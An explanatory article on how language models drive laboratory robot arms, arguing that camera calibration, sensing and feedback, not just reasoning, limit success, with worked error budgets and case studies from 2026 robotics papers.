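# Calibration, sensing and feedback as limits on language models that control laboratory robots

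## From a written instruction to a moving robot arm

Large language models, the technology behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, can operate laboratory robots. A person writes what an experiment should achieve, the model works out the steps, and software turns the model's output into commands for a robot arm, a pipetting machine or an instrument. Automated laboratories already run whole series of experiments, but people must still program each procedure in advance, and a model could save them much of that work.

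A language model can write a plausible protocol in seconds, but a robot arm that follows it may still close its fingers beside the tube, drop the lid or pour too much. One explanation is that these errors come from problems with calibration (measuring the constants that relate a sensor reading or motor command to a true physical quantity), sensing and feedback rather than reasoning. Whether that is right depends largely on what counts as reasoning, and following one instruction from the written sentence to the balance reading helps to assess it.

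### One instruction, stage by stage

In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave a robot two separate tasks that together are almost exactly "put 20 g of water in the beaker and heat it to 45 °C". Their bench at the University of Notre Dame has one arm with a two-finger gripper and a wrist camera, two fixed cameras, a balance and an ordinary hot plate. The model, Claude Opus 5.5, works as a coding agent, which writes, runs and revises programs over many steps.

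The plan comes mostly from what the model learned in training, so nobody has to explain that the arm must lift the water cup and tilt it over the beaker, or that the beaker then goes to the hot plate. Training cannot supply the tolerance or the timing, so Xu and colleagues specified in the task a tolerance of 1 g and a heating time of five minutes at 45 °C. The model then has to find the objects on the bench, in this case a 50 mL plastic cup and a 100 mL glass beaker, whose current positions are shown only in the camera images.

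An arm cannot go to "the cup". It goes to a pose, which is a position together with an orientation, and the six numbers of a pose mean nothing without a coordinate frame, the origin and axes that they refer to. The camera and the arm have different frames. If *p*<sub>cam</sub> is a point on the cup in the camera's frame, and *T*<sub>base,cam</sub> is the camera's own pose in the frame of the arm's base, the arm needs

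*p*<sub>base</sub> = *T*<sub>base,cam</sub> · *p*<sub>cam</sub>.

On the Notre Dame bench, the model reads the vessel's pixel coordinates from a wrist-camera image overlaid with a grid. Small programs then convert these coordinates into a target position for the arm, using the camera model and the arm's pose at that moment. Any calibration error becomes an error in the target position. The model must also choose the gripper's orientation. The gripper held the pouring vessel from the side with the spout above one finger, so when the spout pointed another way, the gripper's approach had to rotate to match.

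Motors turn joints, so software still has to convert the pose into joint angles. The opposite conversion, forward kinematics, is easy. Given the dimensions of the arm, it is a function *f* that returns the gripper's pose for any set of joint angles *q*. Inverse kinematics searches for a *q* such that *f*(*q*) equals the desired pose. There may be several answers, or none if the cup is out of reach. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver that returns the best configuration it can find whether or not the pose is reachable. The software therefore computes *f*(*q*) afterwards and rejects the motion if the resulting pose is too far from the requested one. This stage uses a geometric model of the arm and its proprioception, the arm's readings of its own joints.

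The arm needs a path as well as a final pose. In Bagherieh and colleagues' system, built at Apple, the model supplies waypoints for the tool centre point, the spot between the fingertips that motion commands refer to. Each waypoint specifies a pose, an arrival time and whether the gripper is open or closed. The position between two waypoints follows *p* = *p*<sub>0</sub> + σ(*u*)(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>), where *u* runs from 0 to 1 and σ is a smooth curve that starts and stops the arm gently. The orientation turns by the same fraction, and the solver produces one set of joint angles for every control step. Xu and colleagues use a safety program that rejects any motion faster than 30° per second, and any checked path that takes the tool centre point below a set height or into a "collision box" around an obstacle. The agent itself sends those boxes, so a misplaced box leaves the obstacle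 unprotected.

The steps up to this point involve only geometry. Once the fingers touch the cup, the outcome depends on factors that appear in neither the instruction nor the first photograph: how firmly the plastic resists, whether the cup slips, and how fast water leaves the lip. The agent at Notre Dame tested its grip by comparing images from before and after a short lift, and it read the balance during the pour. In a later task on the same bench, about 0.8 g of liquid arrived after the command to stop, which would use up most of a 1 g tolerance.

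The result is also measured. For the pour, this means subtracting the initial balance reading from the stable final one and checking the bench for spills. The hot plate has no computer connection, so the arm turned the knob while a camera read the display. The display gives the temperature of the plate, so this test doesn't quite match the instruction, and anyone who needs the water itself at 45 °C would want a probe in the beaker. Xu and colleagues' first attempts at both tasks succeeded by the criteria the team had set. The 20 g pour took 21 minutes of agent and robot time, including 18 minutes of reasoning and programming.

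Engineers call an action open loop if nothing measures its result, such as tilting the cup for four seconds, and closed loop if measurements correct it, such as tilting the cup until the balance nears 20 g. An action can be closed loop for one quantity and open loop for another. An arm's own controller measures and corrects its joint angles, but the arm can reach every angle exactly and still miss a cup whose position nobody measured.

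### Machines that never have to look for the beaker

A liquid handler, a machine that pipettes between containers at predefined positions, skips most of these stages. A program specifies a source, a destination and a volume, and the machine looks up the coordinates. The manufacturer and the technician who loaded the deck have already determined where everything is. A robot arm on an ordinary bench has to work out the positions again for every run. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the operator moved the cup, the dishes and the hot plate between runs, and in one series the beaker's spout faced a different way each time.

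The best-known early demonstrations took place on the structured side of this divide. Coscientist and ChemCrow, both from 2023, connected language models to chemistry equipment. According to Xu and colleagues, Coscientist drove liquid handlers by writing instrument code from the documentation of the machines' software commands, and ChemCrow planned and ran four syntheses on a cloud-connected platform. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review by Zhu and Cai (2026), classes both as controlled physical experiments, which can establish feasibility in the apparatus used but provide little evidence of transfer to other instruments. That seems fair. The two systems showed that a model could plan chemistry and write working instrument code, but not that it could find and pick up a beaker.

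### Four ways to connect a model to an arm

The harness is the software that gives a model its observations and tools and carries out its commands. Its designer decides how much of the chain above to leave to the model. Four arrangements are common, and the last uses a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network trained on robot data that maps images and an instruction directly to arm motions.

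| Interface | What the model sends | When it sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Calling skills | The name of a ready-made routine and an object, such as "pick, cup" | After each routine |
| Writing a program in advance | A complete control program | After the run, if at all |
| Commanding gripper poses | One target pose, or a short series, with a gripper opening | After each motion |
| Supervising a VLA | Approval, a correction or a new instruction | At every step or every few steps |

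A language model has the least to do when it chooses from a set of prebuilt skills. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that controls a real mobile robot through a short list of actions, including navigate, perceive, pick, place and insert. Conventional software handles the object detection, pose estimation, grasp selection, motion planning and inverse kinematics needed for "pick". The model reads statements such as "the multimeter is on table 1" and decides what to do next, but its choices can still lead to an unsafe motion. Asked for any tool it could "screw with", the model chose a screwdriver over a power drill because the screwdriver was lighter, although its prompt warned that the small screwdriver was harder to grasp. The resulting motion would have hit the table, so a person pressed the emergency stop.

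A program written in advance can use cameras and react to what they show, but only in ways the model foresaw. If the cup slips and the program doesn't check for that, the arm will go through the pouring motion without the cup. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the model write a program, test it in simulation, and give the model a report so it can edit the code before the next round. The model therefore has to anticipate problems before a run and diagnose them afterward.

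When a model sends pose commands directly, it stays in the control loop. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had models send seven numbers for each arm of a real two-armed robot: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper opening. Software does the inverse kinematics, trims commands that exceed the hardware's limits and caps how far the arm may travel at once. The model then receives new images and joint readings, and it has 40 such actions to finish the task. It has to decide where to grasp, from which side and how wide to open the gripper, and judge whether the last move worked.

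In supervision, the VLA produces the motions and the language model judges them. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes a version tested at Anthropic in which the model could accept, adjust or replace each proposed motion. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboThink*, consult the model less often, after each of the first three short bursts of motion and then after every fourth. A supervisor may detect that the hand is drifting left, but the robot's network never learned to follow a correction such as "push right, slightly". Adding such corrections to the ordinary instruction lowered one strong network's success rate under a random drift from 42% to 16%, and Zhang and colleagues had to train a separate channel for them.

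Working systems combine these arrangements. Xu and colleagues' agent writes its routines during the run, observes what they do and stores the ones worth keeping. Later runs call these stored routines much like skills.

### What the bottleneck claim says

Isola (2026) recalls in *Robot-Use Agents* that, until recently, researchers commonly thought language models might help with high-level planning but were not suited to full control of a robot. They argued that the models respond too slowly, have poor spatial intelligence and understand cause and physics too weakly. The last two objections are about reasoning, but not the kind needed to write a protocol.

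Two kinds of reasoning need to be distinguished here. Abstract reasoning is used to work out which steps to take and in what order, such as weighing first, then pouring, then heating. Spatial and physical reasoning is used to work out where the rim of the cup is, how hard to squeeze it and what went wrong last time. It is quite possible for abstract reasoning to be nearly solved for simple bench work while spatial and physical reasoning still limits everything the robot does.

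A case in *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) shows how hard it can be to separate physical faults from reasoning. In simulation, a coding agent kept placing an object 5–8 cm from its target. It rewrote the motion controller six times, but the error stayed the same size, so it concluded that the controller could not be the cause. It traced the error to the code that converts depth-camera pixels into positions, which had the image rows upside down. Correcting this reduced the error to 1.4–1.9 cm. The fault was in the sensing, but the agent fixed it by inference, without a new sensor or human inspection.

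The claim that calibration, sensing and feedback are the bottleneck is therefore best split into two claims. The weaker claim is that, with current models, most failed runs on a laboratory bench fail even though the list of steps was correct. The stronger claim is that improving calibration, sensing or feedback while keeping the same model would rescue more of those runs than using a better model on the same bench. The weaker claim doesn't imply the stronger one, because a better model may also be better at spatial and physical reasoning.

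Neither part can be about language models in general. Zhu and Cai argue that any reported result applies to a configured system, which includes the model, the harness, the environment and whoever delegates the task. Berman and colleagues' experience supports this, since the same model looked weak or strong depending on the robot body and the control interface. Conclusions about liquid handlers may not hold for arms, and conclusions about skill-calling may not hold for direct pose commands.

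### Tests that could decide it

The most direct test of the stronger claim, that the bench sets the limit, is to change the model and keep everything else the same. Bagherieh and colleagues ran 13 models in one harness, and Chen and colleagues gave eight models the same skills and the same form of feedback. If the claim is right, the models should get similar scores. This design can't show which ability produced a gain, because a newer model is usually better at seeing, planning and writing code all at once.

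Bagherieh and colleagues kept the same model and varied the information it received. They removed their perception software, then depth measurements, then camera calibration, and finally replaced the images with written descriptions. The tests ran in simulation, where depth has no noise and the camera positions are exact, so the starting condition was better than on any real bench. The experiment measures the effect of a missing sensor, not of one that is slightly wrong.

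Fault injection tests the effect of small errors by adding a known, undisclosed error to the system. Zhang and colleagues added a constant offset to every motion command. *SEAR* (2026) describes a set of simulated faults that includes commands 5 to 50% too strong or too weak, and a robot base shifted by anything from 1 cm and 2° to 15 cm and 25°. A sweep in *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) adds one perception fault at a time, such as depth noise or a displaced camera. Because the error is known, so is the cause of any loss in performance. The experimenter must also show that the task is still possible under the fault. *SEAR* does this, where the fault has an exact inverse, by replaying recorded demonstrations with that inverse applied. Real lab benches are harder to analyze because they have several small faults at once, some of which change during the day.

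The remaining method is to assign causes to the failures afterwards. In *RoboQuest*, Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026) sorted failed episodes in simulated kitchens into four kinds: missing evidence, a wrong decision, a scene that the robot's own exploration had disturbed, and a failed action. They also tested the physical skills in isolation, with the hidden information supplied, which gives an independent check on how often execution should cause a failure.

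Attribution is the easiest of these methods to get wrong, because a failure often becomes visible long after it began. In Chen and colleagues' wrench-hanging task, an agent that received only the outcome of each episode kept rewriting the final reach, when the error was an earlier misestimate of the position of the wrench's ring. The model's own explanation may also be wrong, so *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) collects models' notes on their failed attempts but treats them as hypotheses. Sound attribution needs records that the model did not write, such as joint readings, camera frames and the balance log.

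## Calibration: converting camera pixels into arm positions

Before software can convert a point in an image into a position the arm can move to, somebody has to measure several constants on each bench. They include the camera's pose, *T*<sub>base,cam</sub>, and values that describe the lens, the arm's dimensions and the length of the gripper. A language model can't recall any of these from its training.

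### From a point to a pixel and back

Camera intrinsics describe the camera itself. They consist of the focal length *f*, in pixels, and the principal point (*c*<sub>x</sub>, *c*<sub>y</sub>), the pixel where the lens's central axis meets the image. A point at (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) in the camera's frame, where *Z* is the distance in front of the lens, appears at the pixel

*u* = *f* · *X*/*Z* + *c*<sub>x</sub>, *v* = *f* · *Y*/*Z* + *c*<sub>y</sub>.

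Real lenses bend straight lines a little, so calibration software usually also fits a few distortion terms. Camera extrinsics are the camera's pose in some outside frame, here *T*<sub>base,cam</sub>.

To position an arm, software must reverse this projection. Computing *X* = (*u* − *c*<sub>x</sub>) · *Z*/*f* requires the distance *Z*, because every point along one line of sight lands on the same pixel. A depth camera or a second view of the same object can supply it. The simulated wrist camera in Bagherieh and colleagues' tests produces images 1,280 pixels wide that cover about 88°, giving a focal length of roughly 660 pixels. At 0.6 m, one pixel therefore spans 0.9 mm, and a model that misplaces the centre of a cup by five pixels is off by 4.5 mm before any other error is added.

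Taking the focal length from a data sheet isn't safe. *Evaluation Protocols and Validation for Cameras in Indoor Healthcare Monitoring* (Dadashzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the specified and actual fields of view of five cameras. The ZED 2, a stereo camera, has a specified horizontal field of view of 110°, but the measured value was 99° at one resolution setting and 82° at another. At the 99° setting, where images are 1,280 pixels wide, the true focal length is about 540 pixels, but the data sheet implies about 450. If an object were 0.6 m away and 11 cm to the side, software that used the data sheet's value would place it more than 13 cm to the side.

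### Hand-eye calibration

Hand-eye calibration finds the fixed pose of a camera relative to the gripper or the base. The classical method uses a checkerboard with squares of known size, so that software can compute the board's pose in the camera's frame from one image. Suppose the camera rides on the gripper and the board lies still on the bench. At stop *i*, the joint angles give the gripper's pose *G*<sub>i</sub> in the base frame, and the image gives the board's pose *C*<sub>i</sub> in the camera's frame. The unknown is *X*, the camera's pose relative to the gripper. Since the board doesn't move, the product *G*<sub>i</sub>*XC*<sub>i</sub> has to be the same at every stop. Setting two stops equal and rearranging gives

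*AX* = *XB*, with *A* = *G*<sub>2</sub><sup>−1</sup>*G*<sub>1</sub> and *B* = *C*<sub>2</sub>*C*<sub>1</sub><sup>−1</sup>.

Here *A* is the gripper's motion between the two stops, and *B* is the same motion measured from the camera's images. If the camera stands beside the bench instead, the operator fastens the board to the gripper, and the same algebra gives the camera's pose in the base frame.

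The choice of motions matters a great deal. Each pose consists of a rotation *R* and a translation *t*, and the part of the equation that determines the camera's offset *t*<sub>X</sub> is

(*R*<sub>A</sub> − *I*) *t*<sub>X</sub> = *R*<sub>X</sub>*t*<sub>B</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub>.

If the gripper slides without turning, *R*<sub>A</sub> equals the identity matrix *I*, the left side is zero, and the data contain no information about the offset. If the gripper always turns about the same axis, the offset along that axis stays undetermined, because a rotation leaves its own axis unchanged. The gripper therefore has to turn about at least two axes that aren't parallel. If it doesn't, the software will often still return one of the many values that fit.

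Published accuracy figures for this procedure differ by a factor of about ten. Checkerboard calibration can reach millimetre-level accuracy, according to *cuRoboV2* (2026), which describes motion-planning software. *PlaneHEC* (2025) reports an error of 3.35 mm from 30 sets of data on a flat surface, using an arm that repeats its positions to 0.05 mm and a camera whose depth readings are off by up to 10 mm. The arm wasn't the limiting factor, and combining many views brought the error below the camera's own. But in *Checkerboard No More* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a checkerboard routine tested at 25 camera placements had a median error of 2.34 cm, and only 40% of placements had errors under 2 cm.

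A quick calibration from awkward camera positions can be off by a few centimetres even though a careful one can be accurate to a few millimetres, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. The test allowed eight stops per calibration, and some cameras stood so far away that the routine returned no result at six of the placements. The error was also averaged over the surface of the whole arm, and the reference came from a board of the same kind.

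Zhang and colleagues' own method, HECK, replaces the board with the arm itself, whose shape is known. It uses the joint angles and a geometric model to predict how the arm should look from any candidate camera pose, and two neural networks compare that prediction with the depth image. An estimate from one image can be far off, because different stretches of the arm look similar. In three example views, the best first guess was off by 33–44 cm, but after eight arm positions the error had fallen to 3.1 cm or less. With a learned choice of arm positions, the error was under 2 cm for 76% of the placements, with a median of 1.49 cm, compared with 60% for a scripted circular motion. HECK cannot yet detect when it has too little evidence, so a user can't tell from its output which placements are among the 24% with larger errors.

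### Repeatability is not accuracy

Repeatability describes how closely an arm returns to the same place when it repeatedly receives the same joint angles. The ISO 9283 standard defines it as the average distance of the measured positions from their common centre plus three standard deviations. Absolute accuracy is the distance between the requested coordinates and the tool's actual position. Buyers usually see only the repeatability figure. *How Accurate is the Positioning in VR?* (2024), which used a UR5e as a test rig, reports that the manufacturer of this widely used arm states a repeatability of ±0.03 mm and does not directly specify accuracy.

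A robot arm can be much less accurate than it is repeatable. In *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics*, Tobuschat, Duenser and colleagues (2026) tracked a KUKA industrial arm with a laser at 4,571 poses. The arm's rated repeatability is 0.06 mm, but when they fitted only the position of the base and the size of the tool, it missed by 7.6 mm on average, more than a hundred times as much. Correcting the link dimensions and joint-axis directions in the software's model of the arm cut the error to 0.10 mm, and adding terms for bending, heat and gear errors cut it to 0.027 mm. Almost all of the error was therefore in the model, and they reduced it without changing the hardware.

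Much of an arm's positional error usually comes from errors in its zero-offsets, which record where each joint's zero angle really is. Van Wyk, Falco and Cheok (2019), in *Efficiently Improving and Quantifying Robot Accuracy In Situ*, cite research that attributes more than 90% of positional inaccuracy to zero-offsets. An error of 0.1° in the shoulder's offset moves a gripper 0.8 m away by 1.4 mm. After they aligned an arm by eye with the scale marks on its joints, as the manufacturer describes, it still missed by several millimetres on average and by up to 10 mm. Their calibration improved average accuracy fourfold.

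Some arms are much more accurate before calibration. The needle-guidance arm in Gollapudi, Maier and colleagues (2026), *Physically Constrained Kinematic Calibration for High-Precision Robotic Needle Guidance*, had an error of 1.05 mm before calibration and 0.87 mm afterwards. Low-cost arms can also have poor repeatability, which calibration cannot correct. *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) reports a repeatability of 2.63 mm for its own design, compared with 0.1 mm for a Franka Panda research arm.

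Conventional laboratory robots mostly don't need absolute accuracy because people teach them their positions. An operator drives the arm to a plate holder and stores the position, and the arm returns to the same joint angles each time, so any error in the robot's model of its arm cancels out. A language model that estimates a cup's position from an image sends the arm to coordinates it may never have visited, so the full error affects where the arm ends up. A camera on the gripper can reduce this error. If it captures the cup when the arm is close to its grasping pose, the arm's error is nearly the same at both moments and mostly cancels out.

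The tool centre point offset is the fixed vector *t*<sub>tool</sub> from the flange at the end of the arm to the point between the fingertips. If the flange has position *p* and rotation *R*, the fingertips are at *p* + *R* *t*<sub>tool</sub>, so an error in the offset turns with the gripper. Fingers 5 mm longer than the software assumes hit the bench early when the gripper points down and reach 5 mm too far when it points sideways. To measure the offset, an operator can bring the fingertips to the same fixed pin from several directions. The tip position is the same each time, so *p*<sub>1</sub> + *R*<sub>1</sub>*t*<sub>tool</sub> = *p*<sub>2</sub> + *R*<sub>2</sub>*t*<sub>tool</sub>. A few such equations determine *t*<sub>tool</sub>, again only if the gripper turns about more than one axis.

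### An error budget for a dish and a tube

To see what these errors do together, suppose a camera looks at a Petri dish from 0.6 m away and its recorded orientation is wrong by 0.5°. The dish then seems to be 600 mm × tan 0.5° ≈ 5.2 mm from where it is. For illustration, let the depth reading be off by 2 mm, the arm by 1 mm and the tool centre point by 1 mm. Independent errors rarely all point the same way, so engineers combine them by root sum of squares:

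√(5.2² + 2² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 5.7 mm.

| Source of error | Size at the object | Share of the squared total |
|---|---|---|
| Camera orientation, 0.5° at 0.6 m | 5.2 mm | 82% |
| Depth reading | 2 mm | 12% |
| Arm position | 1 mm | 3% |
| Tool centre point | 1 mm | 3% |

Whether an error of 5.7 mm matters depends on the object. A gripper that opens to 85 mm leaves 16 mm on each side of a 53 mm dish, so the grasp should work, although one finger will touch the dish first and push it a little. If all four errors pointed the same way, they would add up to 9.2 mm, which is still within the margin. The median error of a HECK calibration, 14.9 mm, would take up nearly all of it.

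A 12 mm tube going into a 13 mm hole has 0.5 mm of clearance on each side, so the same error is eleven times too large. Better camera calibration alone can't fix this, because even with a perfect camera orientation, the other three errors would combine to 2.4 mm, and each is too large on its own. The camera's orientation would have to be right to within 0.05°. Moving the camera closer helps, since a 0.5° orientation error shifts the position by only 1.3 mm at a distance of 0.15 m, but a task like this generally also needs something like a funnel-shaped opening, a fixture, or visual servoing to correct the motion on the way.

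The root-sum-of-squares figure treats errors as if they changed randomly with each attempt, but a calibration error stays the same. If a robot misses because of an error in the camera pose and tries again without a correction, it will miss by the same amount in the same direction. One good measurement of the miss can therefore correct the next attempt.

### Why calibration drifts

A calibration becomes less accurate if the equipment moves after it is made. Small rotations of a camera probably cause the largest errors, because their effect grows with distance. *RoboCap* (2026), which describes a camera rig for recording human movements, reports that mechanical and thermal stress made the rig drift from its factory calibration, mostly by rotation. It compares this with a pair of Aria smart glasses, in which just taking the glasses off rotated the two stereo cameras by about 25 arcminutes (0.42°)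 relative to each other. If a whole camera turned by that much, an object 0.6 m away would appear to move by 4.4 mm.

The same 0.42° rotation causes a larger error if it affects only one camera of a stereo pair. Stereo cameras compute depth from the small shift between the left and right images, and on the *RoboCap* rig one pixel of shift corresponds to about 1 cm of depth at 0.65 m. With a focal length of 600 pixels, turning one camera sideways by 0.42° moves its image by more than four pixels, which produces a depth error of about 4 cm. This figure is pessimistic for cameras bolted to a bench, which flex less than glasses do.

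There is no such limit on how far an accidental bump can shift a camera. Robots that rely on a single calibration degrade without warning after a shift, because each new image looks normal and only the arm's misses reveal the fault. Zhang and colleagues moved a camera by 24.3 cm in the middle of a recording to test whether HECK would detect the change. The error jumped by the full distance and was back under 2 cm two frames later. In 23 of 25 such tests, with shifts of 6 to 55 cm, it fell below 3 cm within four frames. Those shifts were large, though, and a method with a typical error of 1.5 cm would struggle to detect the half-degree shift in the budget above.

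Heat has a smaller effect. Dadashzadeh and colleagues ran four depth cameras for two hours and found that they warmed quickly for the first half hour, then levelled off. In warmer rooms, the depth readings of two models drifted substantially more, while a third stayed nearly stable. *Commissioning and clinical outcome assessment of a novel surface-guided radiation therapy* (2026) reports shifts of up to 0.4 mm in depth and no more than 0.1 mm sideways as the cameras in a system for positioning radiotherapy patients changed temperature. Letting cameras warm up for half an hour before calibration seems an easy precaution.

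Arms also expand as they warm. Tobuschat and colleagues ran their arm for about five hours before testing its repeatability, but its position still varied with the room temperature over the following night. They estimated expansion at 13 to 32 micrometres per metre for each degree, so a 5 °C change would lengthen a metre of arm by at most 0.16 mm. That is negligible for a dish, but it is a third of the margin around the tube.

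An arm also sags under its own weight and its load, and the amount depends on its pose. For the stiff KUKA, adding this bending to the model lowered the mean error from 0.10 to 0.07 mm. A light bench arm lifting a full bottle will probably bend more, and a calibration done with an empty gripper won't account for the bottle's weight. Wear shifts the joints' zero-offsets over months, so manufacturers advise owners to reset them periodically. Gollapudi and colleagues imitated larger shifts by adding joint-angle offsets to one set of measurements. The error rose to 3.2 mm, and recalibration brought it back to 0.7 mm.

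The remaining causes are routine changes in the lab, such as fitting new fingertips of a different length or pushing the hot plate aside to reach a socket. An arm on wheels has the same problem at every stop. *A comparative study on the accuracy & repeatability of mobile robotic platforms* (2026) checked four mobile platforms with a laser tracker and found median position errors between 8.2 and 63.5 mm while they stood still. Even the best platform was off by more than 10 mm in 42% of measurements, so an arm on such a base can't reuse stored coordinates and has to measure its position again each time it parks.

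### Markers, touch-off points and recalibration

The most common remedy for moved equipment is the fiducial marker, a printed black-and-white pattern that a camera can use to determine the marker's identity and pose. The robot stores the position of, say, a plate holder relative to a marker on the same instrument. If somebody shifts the instrument, the marker and holder move together and the stored offset remains valid. *Towards Robotic Laboratory Automation Plug & Play* (2021) explains why mobile laboratory robots depend on markers: the base alone can position itself only to within about 50 mm, while one laboratory arm is specified to 0.09 mm. Markers also suit glassware, because many depth sensors fail on transparent vessels and identical bottles may hold different chemicals. *quARtet Marker* (2026) points out that markers are also cheap to print and to replace after contamination.

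A square marker's tilt is hard to measure from nearly head-on, because the estimate relies mainly on how the square narrows and distorts, and its shape hardly changes near that angle. A marker 100 pixels wide that tilts by 5° narrows by only 0.4 pixels. Wrist cameras often approach from straight ahead, and the *quARtet* design tries to improve measurement in this case. An error in the marker's orientation causes a position error that grows with the distance from the marker to the target. A 1° error shifts the estimated position of a holder 20 cm away by 3.5 mm.

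Most of the labour is in the setup, but someone must also keep every marker clean and out of the gripper's way. *Towards Robotic Laboratory Automation Plug & Play* (2022) describes the usual setup routine, in which an operator drives the robot to each station, makes sure the marker is in view and stores the pose. The paper proposes a digital model of the laboratory to avoid this manual teaching.

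Touch-off points are used to check the arm and fingertips without a camera. The arm lowers its fingertips onto a pin or machined corner at a measured position, and the difference between the expected and actual readings is the error at that spot. A single point reveals a shift but not a rotation. Three points that don't lie on one line are enough to fully relate two coordinate frames, and Van Wyk and colleagues used three gripper positions to register their laser tracker to the robot's base. The method requires a permanently clear patch of bench, a way to sense gentle contact and some robot time before each run. It also can't detect that a camera has moved unless the camera looks at the same pin.

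Scheduled recalibration covers everything, but the time it takes depends on the instruments. Van Wyk and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to collect their data with a low-cost motion-capture camera and about 3.5 hours with the laser tracker, which kept losing its target when the arm made large movements. HECK takes about two minutes and needs no operator. The quick tool in *cuRoboV2* matches the arm's known shape to a depth image after the user draws a box around the arm, and its developers found the result good enough for pick-and-place and avoiding collisions.

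A laboratory cannot tell from any of these schedules when a fault began. If Friday's calibration reveals that a camera has turned by half a degree, every run since the previous calibration is suspect. A marker in a fixed, known place narrows that window with little effort, because the robot can check it before each run and stop if the marker seems to have moved.

### An agent that calibrated its own camera

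Bagherieh and colleagues describe a case in which their agent, AMP1, did the calibrating itself, instead of a person or software written for the purpose. In a simulated test without perception software, depth data or camera calibration, AMP1 had to pack canned foods into a bin. It had colour images from two fixed cameras and one on the wrist, the arm's proprioception and a geometric model of the arm. It could see the cans in every image but was given no way to convert pixels into positions.

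The wrist camera offered a way out, because it moves with the gripper and the joint readings give the gripper's pose at any moment. AMP1 collected five views, in which it shifted the gripper, lowered it and turned it about its own axis. It then matched features between the images with SIFT, a standard algorithm that finds small distinctive patches and recognises them from other viewpoints. There was no checkerboard, so the positions of these patches were unknown too. The agent wrote a program that solved for everything at once, a method known as bundle adjustment. The program looked for the intrinsics *K*, the camera's pose *X* relative to the gripper and the patch positions *P*<sub>j</sub> that minimise

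Σ<sub>i,j</sub> ‖ *u*<sub>ij</sub> − π(*K*, (*G*<sub>i</sub>*X*)<sup>−1</sup>*P*<sub>j</sub>) ‖².

Here *u*<sub>ij</sub> is the pixel where patch *j* appeared in image *i*, and π is the projection from a 3D point to a pixel. The sum is small when the assumed camera parameters project every patch close to the pixel where it appeared.

The fit converged but put the camera 2.8 m up the tool's axis, which is absurd for a camera mounted on a gripper. The cause was again the gap in *AX* = *XB*. The tool's axis pointed the same way in all five views, and the gripper had turned only about that axis. Moving the camera and every patch the same distance along the axis leaves all the pixels unchanged, so any distance fits equally well, and the program returned an arbitrary one.

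AMP1 diagnosed this and added two views with the tool tilted. In a tilted view the axis points elsewhere, so the false 2.8 m would move the camera in a different direction from the patches, and the predicted pixels would no longer match the image. A new fit to all seven views produced a usable camera calibration. The table surface came out as a plane, although the agent had not supplied one. As a further check, the agent projected the patches back onto an image.

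After calibrating the camera, the agent located the tops of two cans by intersecting lines of sight from six of the views. It used two more views to locate the far corners of the bin and a mustard bottle standing inside it. Calibration and measurement took the first 16 of the episode's 44 model calls, all before the first grasp, and the episode succeeded.

A model can evidently learn from training how to measure a bench's constants, including which motions leave some of them undetermined, though training can't supply the constants themselves. In this episode, the agent took longer without calibration but still completed the task. That wasn't a fluke, since with Claude Opus 5.5 the agent's success rate across the whole benchmark fell only from 83% to 76% without these inputs. Simulation did make calibration easier, because a simulated arm doesn't sag or wear, whereas on a real arm each *G*<sub>i</sub>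 would include the arm's own error. A bare bench with a few glass beakers would also offer far fewer image patches to match.

On real arms, AMP1 was calibrated, but incorrectly. Its difficulties there were mostly collisions, mainly with the table, the walls of a bin and itself. Bagherieh and colleagues attribute these partly to motion planning that is sensitive to camera calibration. If the camera has moved since it was calibrated, the planner misplaces the obstacles as well as the target.

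In one real task, putting cups in a drawer, the agent saw in the wrist image that the gripper wasn't aligned with the drawer's knob. It closed the gripper to measure the gap, attributed it to calibration error and shifted its commands by 3.5 cm along one axis. It noted that an offset of about 3 cm might affect later grasps, and it kept correcting for the offset in the following subtasks. An error of that size would make even the easy dish grasp fail. If a 3 cm error at a distance of 0.6 m came entirely from the camera's orientation, the orientation would be off by nearly 3°.

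A correction like this can fail if the agent has guessed the cause of the error wrongly. The agent measured the gap in one place, and if the fault was a rotation, the same shift will be wrong at the other end of the bench. The 3 cm is also the agent's own estimate, and a wrong tool centre point could have produced a similar picture. The cause hardly matters for opening the drawer, but whoever prepares the next run needs to know it to decide whether to recalibrate the camera or measure the fingertips.

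## Sensing glassware, liquids and instrument readings

The error budget for the Petri dish allowed 2 mm for the depth reading, which is realistic for a matte object such as a cardboard box. But much of what is on a laboratory bench is glass, polished metal or wet plastic. A depth camera can misplace these surfaces by centimetres, and recalibrating it won't help, because the light reaching the sensor has come from something other than the surface being measured.

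### How depth cameras measure distance

To measure the shift between a stereo camera's two images, software matches small patches of the scene. This shift is the disparity *d*, in pixels, and it is larger for nearby objects. With a focal length of *f* pixels and lenses a distance *B* apart, called the baseline, the distance is

*z* = *fB*/*d*.

Differentiating this with respect to *d* and substituting *d* = *fB*/*z* shows how an error in the disparity, ε<sub>d</sub>, becomes an error in the distance:

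ε<sub>z</sub> = *z*² ε<sub>d</sub> / (*fB*).

The RealSense D435, a common robot camera, has a focal length of roughly 425 pixels and a baseline of roughly 50 mm. If the software matches patches to within 0.1 pixel, the depth error at 600 mm is 600² × 0.1 / (425 × 50) ≈ 1.7 mm. At twice the distance, the error is four times as large, 6.8 mm. Lower image resolution also increases the error because it shortens the focal length in pixels. *Best-Known-Methods for Tuning Intel® RealSense™ D400 Depth Cameras for Best Performance* (Grunnet-Jepsen, Sweetser and Woodfill) recommends 848 × 480 pixels for the D435 and warns that lower settings degrade its depth precision.

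A structured-light camera replaces one of the lenses with a projector that casts a known pattern of dots or stripes. Software works out the distance from where each part of the pattern lands in the image. The geometry is the same as for stereo, so the error formula still applies.

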